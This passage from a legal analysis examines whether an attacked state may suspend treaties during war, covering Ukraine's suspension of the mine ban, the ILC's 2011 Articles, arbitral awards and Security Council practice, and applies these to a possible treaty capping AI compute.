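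Zavorotko and Plotnikov accept part of this. They mention that in 1941 the United States cited war as a fundamental change when it ended its obligations under the Load Line Convention, a treaty on how heavily merchant ships may be loaded, but they concede that this precedent hardly helps with a treaty meant for war. They reply that Ukraine is relying on the collapse of its security guarantees and an alleged genocide, which are much graver than the outbreak of another war. Human Rights Watch answers that the ban applies to every armed conflict, whatever its gravity and whoever started it.

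Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, is slightly more open to Ukraine's position in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). Kolb notes that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention came into force. But the rule excludes only changes that the parties actually foresaw, not those they could have foreseen, so Human Rights Watch's point that Ukraine could have expected some future war does not settle the matter. Ukraine might have consented on the implied condition that it would not have to fight, at a disadvantage, a non-party willing to use mines. Even so, Kolb doubts that war can count as a fundamental change for a ban on using a weapon.

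Hollis's argument is stronger. Russia was outside the treaty when Ukraine ratified it, and Ukraine accepted a rule on wartime withdrawal that made no exception for enemies outside the treaty. The size of the invasion may have been unforeseen, but the rule does not depend on the size of the war.

Human Rights Watch also argues that Ukraine cannot use Article 62 at all, because Article 73 of the Vienna Convention excludes the outbreak of hostilities, and it quotes a leading academic commentary in support. This argument is not enough, because Article 73 only leaves open the effect of hostilities on treaties. If Article 73 takes Ukraine's case out of the Vienna Convention, the case falls under the law on how war affects treaties. That law is the subject of the 2011 Articles, so the argument against using Article 62 makes Article 14 more relevant.

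Ukraine's strongest textual argument is that Article 20(3) restricts only withdrawal. The Vienna Convention treats suspension as a separate option, so the treaty's silence on suspension might leave it available. That reading is possible, but it would be odd for the drafters to block a withdrawal that takes six months and allow a suspension that takes effect immediately.

Kolb avoids this result by treating suspension as a lesser form of withdrawal. A state that may leave a treaty may also suspend it, but only under the same conditions. On this reading, Ukraine's suspension is not void, but it takes effect only when the war ends. That is little use to Ukraine, which wanted the suspension to apply during the war. Kolb adds that even a good argument under Article 62 would not have released Ukraine at once, because the Vienna Convention's procedure gives the other parties a chance to object.

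Hollis also considers the other possible excuses. Russia cannot breach a treaty that it never joined, and even if it had joined, the Vienna Convention does not let a state respond to a breach by suspending humanitarian protections. The law of state responsibility similarly forbids countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts taken to make a wrongdoer comply) that violate humanitarian obligations. It allows a plea of necessity in extreme cases, but not where the obligation itself excludes the plea, as the words "never under any circumstances" appear to do.

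### The objections and the December 2025 meeting

Belgium, Austria and Switzerland sent formal objections to the UN on 17 October 2025. Norway followed three days later and Colombia on 4 December, while Ireland objected to Ukraine directly. They were a small group among the treaty's more than 160 parties, and they included governments friendly to Ukraine. In *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), the Swiss Federal Council condemned Russia's war and mentioned the 100 million Swiss francs it had approved for mine clearance in Ukraine. It objected because the treaty does not provide for suspension and delays withdrawal until a war is over. In its formal objection, which Kolb translates, Switzerland said that Ukraine's announcement "has no legal effect".

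The parties met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 2025. They regretted the five withdrawals but described them as an exercise of national sovereignty under Article 20. They were firmer about Ukraine, affirming in their final report that no party may suspend the treaty and therefore its obligations under it. The report called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to engage further within the treaty and proposed a cooperative dialogue. Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), which clears mines in Ukraine, welcomed the outcome in *States Parties Affirm*, arguing that accepting the suspension would have opened "a back door" in wartime, when civilians need the treaty most.

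Zavorotko and Plotnikov had already questioned the authority of any such decision. They pointed out that the meeting has no power to judge violations, and they doubted that Ukraine would respect its opinion after the treaty's bodies had ignored Ukraine's problem for a decade. They are right that the meeting is not a court, but the parties' agreement on what their treaty means carries weight in interpreting it. The more serious weaknesses are that the final report does not list Ukraine among the attending states and gives no reasons for the decision. It does not mention Article 62, so Kolb's doubt about changed circumstances remains unanswered.

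The decision does not appear to have changed what Ukraine does. Ukraine had obtained American anti-personnel mines in November and December 2024, more than six months before the suspension, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) reported that in June 2026 there were signs from several sources that Ukrainian forces were still using mines and that people in Ukraine were manufacturing them, though the scale of use was unclear. It called such conduct a clear violation if confirmed. In December 2026 Ukraine still regarded the treaty as suspended, according to Global Rift.

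Hollis had predicted something like this in July 2025. Other parties would have grounds to complain, but the treaty refers disputes only to the meeting of the parties. Hollis expected governments to tolerate some unlawful conduct, given Ukraine's predicament, and to try to bring Ukraine back through discussion. The case is therefore good evidence of how states read a wartime limit, but much weaker evidence that such a limit restrains a country fighting for survival.

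### Would Article 14 have helped Ukraine?

Article 14 would have suited Ukraine's complaint better than Article 62. Ukraine would not have had to prove what anyone assumed in 1997 or 2005. Its claim to be the defender was strong, and even Hollis, who rejects its position on mines, calls the claim "absolutely legitimate". Article 14 can also cover treaties with states other than the attacker, and Ukraine needed this because Russia was not a party to the mine treaty.

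Kolb and Hollis both hold that a state may suspend a treaty only on grounds found in the treaty itself or in the Vienna Convention, and Article 14 is in neither. The ILC would answer that Article 73 of the Convention leaves the effects of war to other rules. But the 2011 Articles are not binding, so Ukraine would have had to show that Article 14 reflects customary law.

Ukraine would also have had to pass the incompatibility test. It had fought a full-scale war for more than three years without claiming release from the ban, which suggests that the ban made its defence harder but not impossible. If a serious handicap is enough to meet the test, Ukraine has a case. Zavorotko and Plotnikov point to the Russian minefields that stalled Ukraine's own offensive, but they also quote the director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, who said that mines "will do nothing to help against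 Russia".

Even if Ukraine had passed the test, Article 14 would probably not have released it from the ban on using mines. The article does not override provisions designed for armed conflict. A ban on using a weapon "under any circumstances" and a clause that delays withdrawal until a war ends are both very clear examples of such provisions. Hollis similarly thinks that the ILC's work suggests any general claim to suspend a humanitarian treaty faces "an uphill struggle", and that a lawful war of self-defence should not change the rules on how to fight it.

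Ukraine could more easily have defended suspending only part of the Ottawa Convention, which Article 14 allows. Kolb describes the Convention as primarily a disarmament treaty, which belongs to humanitarian law only in part, through its ban on use. Ukraine could have continued to accept that ban and suspended only its duty to destroy its remaining stockpile. It was already failing to meet this duty, and had told the other parties that it would destroy the mines after the war. But a partial suspension would have left Ukraine with mines that it could not lay, and the Convention's phrase "never under any circumstances" covers stockpiling as well as use.

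The procedure in Article 9 of the 2011 Articles would not have helped either. The objections from Switzerland and the others would have left the question open until the parties settled it peacefully, which is roughly where Ukraine and its critics are now.

### When the attacker is not a party

The ILC wanted the victim to be freer than the aggressor, which is impossible when only the victim has joined the treaty. Russia had not joined the mine ban, so it had no obligations under it that Article 15 could stop it from suspending. The other parties could either keep Ukraine bound while Russia was free or accept that the ban restrained neither army.

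For many arms treaties, it would be very hard to justify binding only the attacked state, because a state usually limits its tanks in exchange for its neighbour's promise to do the same. The mine ban instead protects the people who live near the mines, and they need protection whatever the enemy does. A Ukrainian minefield will mostly endanger Ukrainians, some of them decades from now. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, at least 84 per cent of them civilians, according to Global Rift.

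Zavorotko and Plotnikov have a good reply about the same civilians. If Ukraine keeps to the ban and loses ground as a result, Russian forces will mine the land they capture, without records and with no treaty to restrain them. Ukraine's use of mines could therefore leave fewer mines in Ukrainian soil overall. This depends on how much ground the mines would help Ukraine hold, and neither the two officers nor Human Rights Watch gives enough evidence to tell.

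Almost any losing defender could use this reply to defend using almost any forbidden weapon. MAR and other non-governmental organisations warned in a joint statement to the December meeting that accepting suspension could undermine all disarmament treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government under attack is badly placed to judge when an exception is justified, which is a reason to settle the question in peacetime.

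But settling it in peacetime affects who joins and who stays. Estonia was free to leave the mine ban because it had not yet been attacked, but Ukraine already had been and could not leave. A government that fears invasion may decide to leave such a treaty early or never join, a worry Kolb also raises. Some states already reason this way. A document of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2025) quotes Armenia as making its membership depend on similar commitments from others in its region, and Azerbaijan as staying out because of Armenia's military posture. Lebanon, however, joined during a conflict on its own territory, according to NPA's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Geneva, 15-18 June 2026* (2026). Still, Article 20(3) has the weakness that it prevents withdrawal only after the fighting has started, when the states most afraid of war may already have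 left.

### How a limit on AI development would differ

A compute cap restricts what a state may build, so it resembles the Ottawa Convention's ban on producing mines more than its ban on using them. Unless the treaty mentioned war, a tribunal would have little reason to treat the cap as a provision designed for armed conflict, and the attacked state would have a much better claim under Article 14 than Ukraine had. The special protection for humanitarian treaties might not apply either, in which case the attacked state could suspend the cap if its enemy seriously breached it. The case against Ukraine depended heavily on the Convention's words "never under any circumstances" and on its Article 20(3), so the same argument would not work for an AI limit without similar wording.

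The moral argument for binding the victim depends on what the cap is for. If states adopt it because they fear an AI system that escapes human control, the argument is stronger than it is for mines. Ukraine's government can at least claim to be weighing the danger of mines on behalf of the people who will live with them. An uncontrollable AI system could harm neutral countries as well as both sides in the war, whoever trained it and however just their cause, and no government can accept that risk on behalf of the rest of the world. If the cap exists only to stop two rivals from overtaking each other, it is an exchange of promises, and a state that has just been invaded by its rival has a strong reason to want to be released from its promise. A real treaty would probably have both purposes, and its parties would disagree during a war about which mattered more.

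An attacked state could also be more tempted to break a limit on AI development than a ban on mines. Mines are one defensive weapon among many, and Ukraine still decided that it could not do without them. A government that believed a larger AI model would decide the war would be under more pressure. Returning to compliance would also be harder. Ukraine can eventually clear its minefields, though at great cost, but models trained during a war would remain.

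Membership would also matter more for a compute cap than for the mine ban. That treaty went ahead without the great powers and still achieved a good deal. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. A compute cap that left out a country able to train the most powerful models would do little about the danger those models pose, and it would expose every member to the disadvantage that Ukraine complained of. A useful cap would therefore have to include the likely adversaries. If two of them went to war, the aggressor would be a party to the treaty, and Article 15 could hold it to the limits, provided that someone could establish which state was the aggressor.

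## The view that the articles are too uncertain to rely on

Sceptics think that Articles 14 and 15 describe what the law ought to be, and that governments still disagree about the rules around them. They expect a state at war to look for an argument with firmer support, so they would not be surprised that Ukraine did not cite Article 14 when it suspended the mine ban treaty. If they are right, the parties to a treaty limiting AI development could not count on Article 15 to keep an aggressor bound by it, or on Article 14 to let a defender suspend it.

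### Are the two articles existing law?

The 2011 Articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only where they match customary international law, the unwritten rules that states consistently follow because they believe the law requires them to. Some of the articles record such rules, and others are new rules that the ILC proposed.

Jure Zrilič (2022), in *Armed Conflicts and the Law of Treaties*, argues that many of the articles remain ambiguous and heavily contested because the ILC wanted to push the law towards stable treaties. Zrilič counts the annex and the notice procedure among the new rules, and considers the weighing of factors under Article 6 and the splitting of treaties under Article 11 closer to what states do. Zrilič does not say which group Articles 14 and 15 belong to.

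Some older cases support part of Article 14. In *Techt v. Hughes* (1920), a New York case about a treaty with an enemy state, Judge Benjamin Cardozo asked whether the provision in dispute was "inconsistent with the policy or safety of the nation" in wartime. In the *Wimbledon* case (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany for refusing to let a ship carrying weapons to Poland through the Kiel Canal, where the Treaty of Versailles guaranteed passage. Germany was neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia, but Zrilič reads the judgment as suggesting that it could have suspended the guarantee if the war had threatened its own security. Two dissenting judges, Dionisio Anzilotti and Max Huber, went further and thought that a state could take extraordinary measures for its national defence even if the treaty made no exception for them.

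These opinions support the idea that a treaty may have to give way when it endangers a state in wartime, but they do not support limiting that freedom to the defender. Cardozo's test applies to any nation at war, and the two dissenters expressly included neutral states. Both cases also predate the UN Charter, when the law did not distinguish aggressors from defenders as it does now. The ILC took that distinction from the Institute of International Law's 1985 resolution, which private scholars wrote.

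Article 15 is even harder to prove from state practice. The best evidence would be cases in which an aggressor tried to suspend a treaty and other states rejected the suspension because the aggressor would benefit. Zrilič's survey contains no such case. A tribunal might reach the same result as Article 15 through the general principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong, but that principle includes no method for measuring the profit. The core of Article 14 therefore has a better claim to be customary law than Article 15, but a cautious government lawyer would not treat either as settled.

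### What governments said about them

Governments received the two articles better than the sceptics' case might suggest. The General Assembly's legal committee debated the finished articles in 2011, and the United Nations' *Topical summary of the discussion held in the Sixth Committee* (2012) records what delegations said without naming them. Delegations welcomed both articles. One suggestion was that Article 14 could also have allowed the defender to terminate treaties. On Article 15, one suggestion was to cover every use of force that violates Article 2(4) of the Charter, and another was that the article should not be read as exempting illegal force short of aggression. All three comments would have made the rules tougher on the attacker or more generous to its victim.

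But a government can welcome a rule without accepting that it is already binding, and may welcome it precisely because it is new. The same summary includes a complaint that, for the project as a whole, the ILC should have studied the practice of more states than the United States and the United Kingdom.

The sharper disagreements concerned other articles. Some delegations in 2011 thought the annex too vague, and said that the category of "multilateral law-making treaties" could cover every existing treaty. Others asked how long a "reasonable time" for objecting to a suspension was, and what legal effect an objection would have. One worried that a state eager to change its borders in wartime would misuse the notice procedure. According to Zrilič, who cites statements by the Netherlands, Greece and Sri Lanka, some delegates had asked in 2010 for a flexible, non-mandatory notice rule.

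The 2017 debate raised similar points. In Zrilič's account, Russia, Sudan and Iran were among the states that wanted civil wars left out, while Malaysia and South Africa wanted more research on them. The United States preferred the Geneva Conventions' definition of armed conflict. Algeria, Bangladesh, Iran and Sudan were among the annex's critics. None of the 2017 comments that Zrilič reports is about Article 14 or Article 15.

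Even so, the dispute affects both articles. Article 14 depends on Articles 6, 7 and 9, so a government that rejects the annex or the duty to give notice also rejects part of what determines how Article 14 works. If an attacked state suspends a compute cap without giving notice, for example, whether it has complied with Article 14 depends on Article 9, one of the provisions with the weakest claim to be existing law.

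In 2011 some delegations advised waiting to hold a treaty conference until states were applying the articles in practice and had widely accepted them. But doubt about the articles' standing gives states less reason to apply them, and that lack of practice prolongs the doubt.

### What states at war rely on instead

Zrilič looked for signs of the law on war and treaties, including the 2011 Articles, in the practice that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The method was to collect public statements and reports about suspended or terminated treaties, pick out the types of treaty that earlier wars had affected, and ask whether the law could have justified each step. The survey covered treaties between Russia and Ukraine and treaties between Russia and states outside the war. Zrilič found that no state had so far invoked this body of law in connection with the war. (Two of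 the study's footnotes misnumber Articles 14 and 15 as 15 and 16.)

States had several opportunities to rely on the articles. The European Union partly suspended its visa agreement with Russia, the United Kingdom stopped exchanging tax information to avoid helping the Russian treasury, and Slovenia ended an agreement on cultural centres. They mostly presented these measures as sanctions and left the legal basis unclear. The European Commission did give a legal ground for halting payments to Russian bodies under its Erasmus exchange programme, but it relied on clauses in the grant agreements about events beyond the parties' control.

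Ukraine had relied on other grounds for years. In 2018 it gave notice that it would not renew its friendship treaty with Russia. It used the treaty's own renewal clause and cited Russia's military aggression as a material breach. Zrilič thinks Ukraine could have argued as early as 2014 that the fighting had ended the treaty. Ukraine also kept a 2003 agreement on the Kerch Strait, the passage between the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov, even though it let Russia block visits by other countries' warships.

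Zrilič offers several explanations for Ukraine's silence after 2014. Ukraine may have wanted to preserve relations with Russia and avoid worsening the conflict. Its officials may not have known about the argument, given how new the 2011 articles were, or may have doubted that it would succeed. Only the last explanation depends on the articles being weak, and Zrilič has no direct evidence of what the officials thought.

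The explanation is simpler for Ukraine's supporters. Article 14 covers a state exercising collective self-defence, so a government that relied on it would be claiming to take part in Ukraine's defence by force. Most European governments have tried hard to avoid making that claim. Calling the measure a sanction carried less risk, even if the legal basis was less clear.

Zrilič acknowledges the survey's limits. It ends a few months after the invasion, and states can take a very long time to explain themselves. Britain took almost two centuries to declare that the Nootka Sound Convention of 1790 had ended in 1795 because of war with Spain. Many states also suspend treaties without giving any legal reason, so a search of public statements will miss some cases.

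India also acted without invoking Article 14 in 2025. On 23 April, the day after gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance", a term the Vienna Convention does not use. The treaty, signed in 1960, divides the use of six rivers between India and Pakistan. In a letter to Pakistan, India cited changes in population and energy needs since 1960, Pakistan's alleged support for terrorism, and Pakistan's refusal to renegotiate, which India called a breach.

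The 2011 Articles would have given India little help. Treaties on international watercourses are in the annex, which counts in favour of their continuing in wartime. Open fighting began only in May, two weeks after India's announcement, so India would also have had to show that an armed conflict already existed when it made the announcement. In June 2025 a court of arbitration hearing a dispute under the treaty about Indian hydroelectric plants ruled that the announcement had not ended the court's power to decide the case. It noted that the treaty does not provide for one side to suspend it and continues until both agree to end it. India, which had refused to take part in the case, rejected the ruling. The court was deciding whether it could continue with the case, so the ruling is of little use in working out how an attack affects treaties in general.

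Armenia has taken another approach in two arbitrations that Azerbaijan brought against it over their conflict in Nagorno-Karabakh. In the case under the Energy Charter Treaty, Armenia raised eleven preliminary objections, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on Bifurcation*, a ruling on whether to hear the objections separately. One relies on the treaty's own exception for essential security interests. The tribunal heard preliminary objections on 7 and 8 April 2026, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Tribunal Concludes Hearing* (2026). In the other case, under a European convention on wildlife and habitats, Armenia argues that the law of armed conflict, not the convention, governs much of the alleged damage, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on Bifurcation* (2025). The listed objections in both cases include no separate claim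 that war suspended the treaty.

None of these examples shows a state expressly relying on Article 14 or 15, though one may have done so in correspondence between governments, much of which is private. The examples do show that a government at war usually has alternatives. It will tend to prefer a clause in the treaty itself, because the other side has already accepted it.

### What the tribunal decided in Guris v Syria

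Syria is the exception, because it argued before an international tribunal that hostilities had suspended a treaty. Guris, a Turkish construction company, decided in 2004 to build two cement plants in Syria. After 2011 Kurdish armed groups took control of the areas around them, and theft and armed attacks wrecked the plants. Guris and three Turkish investors sued Syria for about $88 million under an investment treaty between Syria and Turkey. The tribunal ruled on 31 August 2020, and according to Zrilič this was the first time an international adjudicator had applied the 2011 Articles.

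Syria argued that the treaty had stopped operating by April 2011, when Turkey hosted a meeting of an armed Syrian opposition group. It said that Turkey's hostility and the break in diplomatic relations had suspended the treaty automatically, without any need for notice, and that investors could not bring claims for anything that happened during the hostilities. Syria had also argued that the suspension was a countermeasure against Turkish wrongdoing, but dropped that argument at the hearing.

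The tribunal rejected the defence mainly because Syria had never notified Turkey. Turkey has not joined the Vienna Convention, but both sides in the case accepted that the Convention's relevant rules, which require written notice, were customary law. The tribunal also cited Article 9 of the 2011 Articles in a footnote.

The tribunal then explained why Syria would have lost anyway. It held that Article 3, under which war does not automatically suspend treaties, accurately states customary law. Following the ILC's order of inquiry, it looked for provisions about war in the treaty and found two. One promised investments fair treatment "at all times" and full protection, and the other dealt with losses from war and civil disturbance. Finally, it noted that the annex lists agreements on private rights and that the ILC had mentioned investment treaties when discussing them, and it went on to find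 Syria liable.

Zrilič criticises nearly every step, including the duty to notify in Article 9. The European Court of Justice had held in *Racke* (1998) that the European Community could suspend its cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia, which was then breaking up in war, without prior notification. The UN Secretariat's study for the ILC had suggested that the absence of a duty to notify might be the most important difference between this area of law and the Vienna Convention. Zrilič reads Article 9 as guidance, so that a suspension can still take effect if a state at war could not reasonably give notice.

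Zrilič also thinks that the tribunal inferred too much from the treaty's clause on war losses. The clause shows that the parties wanted it to apply in war, but not that they wanted the rest of the treaty to apply too. A few investment treaties, such as the one between Germany and Papua New Guinea, do provide that the whole treaty remains in force during a conflict between the parties. The Syrian treaty has no such provision, and the tribunal could have separated the treaty's provisions under Article 11. The tribunal also relied on one of the factors in Article 6, the treaty's subject matter, and ignored the length and intensity of the war, Syria's loss of control over the area and Turkey's alleged involvement.

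These criticisms are mostly fair, but they would not have given Syria a complete defence. Even on Zrilič's approach, the clauses on protection and war losses would have continued to apply. The criticism about notice is also partly about how Syria argued its case, because a tribunal has little reason to examine whether a rule is customary when both parties agree that it is.

The award supports the 2011 Articles as a whole less than Zrilič fears. Zrilič calls it a "dangerous de facto precedent" because the tribunal treated the articles as a reflection of customary law. But the tribunal expressly said this only of Article 3, which governments had broadly supported. It did not consider Article 14 or 15 when it dealt with suspension. Syria blamed Turkey for the war and accused it of arming Syria's enemies. That might have been the start of an argument about self-defence, but Syria did not claim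 a defender's right to suspend the treaty.

### The pensions award

An earlier ruling on a different war supports the opposite conclusion. When Eritrea became independent from Ethiopia in 1993, the two governments agreed that Ethiopia would go on paying the pensions of its former soldiers and officials living in Eritrea until they agreed on a permanent arrangement. Either government could end the agreement on twelve months' notice. Ethiopia made its last transfer on 30 April 1998, war broke out in May, and the payments stopped. After the war, Eritrea claimed the money before a commission set up by the peace agreement.

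The Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Final Award* (2005) dismissed the claim. The Commission found that the 1993 agreement had created a real obligation, and that modern legal writing gave no "settled guidance on significant points" about what war does to treaties. It concluded that, unless the text or the circumstances plainly show that a treaty should operate during hostilities, one should presume that the parties meant at least to suspend it. It cited, among other authorities, a textbook by Brownlie, who was then the ILC's rapporteur on the subject.

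Article 3 rejects any such presumption. The *Guris* tribunal noted that the pensions award came before the 2011 Articles and distinguished it on the facts. It said that paying pensions to an enemy's citizens was closely tied to Ethiopia's existence as a state, while the investment treaty protected private property. Zrilič replies that the tribunal should have asked whether Syria could reasonably be expected to pay compensation to companies from a country it regarded as hostile.

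The Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission's reasons in its pensions award apply more naturally to a compute cap than to an investment treaty. The Commission did not believe that Eritrea would have agreed to let Ethiopian pension administrators and auditors work on its territory during a war, or that either government would have wanted its officials in regular contact with the other's. Surely a state would not agree to have enemy inspectors in its data centres either. A tribunal that followed the award could presume that the parties meant inspections to stop once they were at war. It might then presume that they meant the cap to stop applying too, since neither could check that the other was complying.

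That result would not depend on who had started the war. Eritrea complained that Ethiopia had stopped the pension payments to weaken Eritrea's army, by forcing the country to choose between spending on pensioners and on defence. The Commission answered that it knew of no authority against cutting off such payments in wartime. Under Article 15, such a military gain would count heavily against an aggressor, but it made no difference in the pensions case. If the Commission's presumption is law and the 2011 Articles are not, an attacker could resume training large models as soon as its victim could.

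### How a non-binding text can still matter

One reply to the sceptics is that lawyers and judges regularly use non-binding texts. The *Guris* tribunal cited another one, the ILC's 2001 articles on state responsibility, as a source of fundamental rules. It also took its questions and their order largely from the 2011 Articles. Zrilič likewise tests suspensions in the war in Ukraine against the 2011 Articles, while arguing that they need revision.

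Zrilič complains partly that the articles have too much influence. If tribunals apply the ILC's preference for stable treaties as though it were settled law, Zrilič argues, the rules on how war affects treaties will become no more flexible than the Vienna Convention, and there will be no point in having them. Zrilič proposes a working group to review modern practice and rewrite the disputed provisions, which would be unnecessary if everyone ignored the articles.

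The articles may also shape how governments argue before any court considers them. An attacked government can cite Article 14, which a UN body has approved, as its reason for suspending a treaty, and its opponents can cite Article 15 to object. Neither side has to prove that its article is customary law if it only wants to persuade other governments. This would probably matter more for an AI limit than for an agreement on visas, because a state that abandoned the limit would be under great pressure to explain why.

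It is much less clear that the articles would restrain a government that had already decided to leave a treaty. The *Guris* tribunal could apply them because the investment treaty let private investors take Syria to arbitration. Many arms treaties, including the mine ban, have no similar procedure. If a treaty capping compute also lacked one, no judge would have to decide which of two warring governments was right.

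## Who decides which state is defending itself

The three views differ most sharply on who identifies the defender. Those who want the attacked state to have more freedom than its attacker need someone to decide which state is the defender. Those who would bind both states to the same limits can largely do without a decision, and the sceptics doubt that one will come in time to matter. The 2011 Articles provide two ways to reach a decision, through a procedure among the treaty's parties or a finding by the Security Council.

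### Notice, objection and settlement

The notice that Article 9 requires goes to the other parties or to the depositary (the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's formal documents). It takes effect when another party receives it, unless it names a later date. Delivery to the depositary does not count as receipt, so under a treaty with fifty parties, one notice could take effect on different days for different parties.

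According to the International Law Commission, receipt of the notification only starts the period in which the other parties can object. The phrase "takes effect" is misleading here because the treaty does not stop on receipt.

Nobody can say in advance how long a state has to object. The ILC thought fixed time limits somewhat unrealistic in wartime, partly because it is hard to choose when they should start, but it also thought that having no deadline would cause disputes. It settled on a "reasonable" period that depends on the treaty and the conflict. If the parties disagree about the length, whoever settles their dispute decides that too. A state that has received no objection after three weeks therefore cannot be sure that it is free to act.

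If a party does object, the states must settle the dispute peacefully, but most ways of doing so need the consent of both sides. Article 9 preserves any duty to arbitrate or go to court that the states accepted earlier, so a disputes clause in the treaty itself should survive the outbreak of war. Without such a clause, the two states have to negotiate while at war, with no deadline and no rule for whose position prevails if the talks fail.

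The ILC does not say outright whether the treaty binds the notifying state in the meantime, but it probably does. Under Article 3, war alone does not suspend a treaty, and the state may go ahead only if nobody objects. Caflisch uses the same reasoning to conclude that the treaty continues to apply to a state that sends no notice.

A state that waits too long can also lose the right to suspend a treaty because of a war. Under Article 12, this happens if, knowing the facts, the state agrees that the treaty continues or behaves as though it does. The commentary encourages states not to commit themselves until the war's effects on the treaty are reasonably clear. But if a government keeps admitting inspectors to its data centres for the first year of a war, out of caution or goodwill, its enemy can argue that it has accepted that the treaty still applies. A careful legal adviser would tell it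 to reserve its rights in writing on the first day.

### An accusation is not a finding

The ILC's commentary divides the application of Article 15 into two stages. In the first, the attacked state calls its enemy an aggressor. From the moment of the aggression, the accused state may no longer claim a right to suspend the treaty unless it gains nothing by doing so. It can still claim the right by denying the aggression or by accusing the other state of aggression, and the situation then remains "in limbo" until the second stage, when the Security Council's decision settles whether the accused state's notice of suspension falls under Article 15 or under the ordinary rules.

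This is hard to reconcile with the preceding paragraph of the same commentary, which states that without a Council determination, the accused state "may act under article 4 and the following articles". So until the Council decides, the accused state seems to be both barred from acting under those articles and free to do so.

One way to reconcile the paragraphs is by time. The accusation would block the accused state while the Council considered the matter, and the ordinary rules would return if the Council failed to decide. But it is very hard to say when the Council has failed, because a veto defeats only one draft resolution and the Council can vote on another a week or ten years later.

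A better reading is that the accused state may use the ordinary procedure in the meantime, but at its own risk. If the Council later finds that it was the aggressor and that it benefited, its notice had no effect from the start. This reading gives both paragraphs a purpose. It also prevents a government from blocking another state's treaty rights merely by accusing it in a letter, which would be a dangerous power because an aggressor could use it too.

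When two states accuse each other of aggression, both readings leave the attacker and its victim in the same legal position until the Council decides, although Articles 14 and 15 were supposed to end that equality. If an accusation blocks the accused state from using the ordinary procedure to suspend a treaty, both states lose that right and claim the special right under Article 14 instead. If it does not, both may use the ordinary procedure.

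### What stops a false claim of self-defence?

Because the ILC dropped the Institute's clause about a later Council finding, Article 14 has no procedure of its own for checking a claim of self-defence. The main safeguard is the requirement that the self-defence accord with the Charter. A state that was not lawfully defending itself had no right to suspend the treaty under Article 14, so its suspension was a breach from the start unless some other rule justified it.

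A state that breaches a treaty must make full reparation, and restoring the earlier situation takes priority over paying compensation. For a compute cap, that might mean deleting every model trained above the limit. In practice, somebody would first have to establish the breach and then confirm that no copies were left.

The other parties can also object under Article 9, and they may know a good deal about who attacked whom. Their objections carry political weight but only open a dispute.

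The duty to report measures of self-defence to the Security Council is a further check. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that a state's failure to report may be evidence about whether it believed it was acting in self-defence. The ICJ used this point against Uganda in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), noting that Uganda had not reported the events that supposedly required it to defend itself.

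A government that suspended an AI limit under Article 14 without reporting to the Council would therefore damage its own case. Filing a report proves very little, though, because a report is easy to file. Opponents could compare it with the separate notice sent to the treaty partners. A state that told the Council it was repelling an invasion, but told its treaty partners it needed larger models for economic reasons, would undermine its claim that the treaty obstructs its defence.

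### How often the Security Council has named an aggressor

The General Assembly adopted its 1974 definition of aggression mainly to guide the Security Council. The definition lists acts such as invasion and bombardment, and treats the first use of force in violation of the Charter as provisional evidence of aggression. But the Council may decide in the circumstances not to make a finding of aggression, and it has hardly ever used the definition as a guide, according to *Definition of Aggression*, Wilmshurst's 2008 introduction to the text.

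The Council has nevertheless used the word. The international lawyer Luciano Pezzano (2024), in *La agresión y los deberes del Consejo de Seguridad*, lists resolutions that condemned aggression or aggressive acts. There are 26 of them, all adopted between 1973 and 1990:

| Whose conduct the resolutions concerned | Resolutions |
|---|---|
| South Africa | 14 |
| Southern Rhodesia | 6 |
| Mercenaries who attacked Benin and Seychelles | 3 |
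| Israel, for attacks in Tunisia | 2 |
| Iraq, for acts against embassies in Kuwait | 1 |

Twenty of the 26 concern two white-minority governments in southern Africa. None concerns a permanent member of the Council.

Pezzano argues that even these were not formal determinations under Article 39 of the Charter, which lets the Council decide that an act of aggression has occurred. In several cases the Council had already classified the situation as a threat to the peace or a breach of the peace, and it did not change that classification. The mercenary resolutions did not attribute the attacks to any state. Most of the 26 resolutions were not adopted under Chapter VII, which contains the Council's enforcement powers. The one on Iraq was, and another scholar, Carrie McDougall, thinks it does look like a determination. Pezzano replies that its English text condemns "aggressive acts", a phrase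 that does not appear in the Charter.

Requiring a formal determination may be too strict for Article 15. Such a determination matters under Article 39 because it allows for sanctions and military action. Article 15 requires only an authoritative identification of the aggressor, and a Council resolution condemning South Africa's "acts of aggression" against Angola surely provides one. A tribunal that required a formal determination would have almost nothing to apply, since specialists commonly say that the Council has never made one.

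The Council can also respond forcefully to an invasion without calling it aggression. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, and when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council found a "breach of the peace". A few weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, the Council condemned Iraq's treatment of embassies. Cuba's delegate objected that the language was excessive, because the Council had not used the word "aggression" for the invasion itself. Iraq was one of the clearest aggressors of the Charter era, but its lawyers could still have argued under Article 15 that the Council had never called it an aggressor.

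The Council's reluctance to call a state an aggressor is understandable. Its first job in a war is to stop the fighting, and a government it has called an aggressor may be less willing to accept its terms. The Council has no particular reason to consider which treaties the label would affect.

The Security Council can act quickly when its members want it to. Israeli aircraft bombed the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization near Tunis on 1 October 1985, and Israel claimed the raid was self-defence against terrorism. Three days later the Council condemned it as an act of armed aggression. The United States could have blocked that finding with a veto, but it abstained.

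### The veto and the invasion of Ukraine

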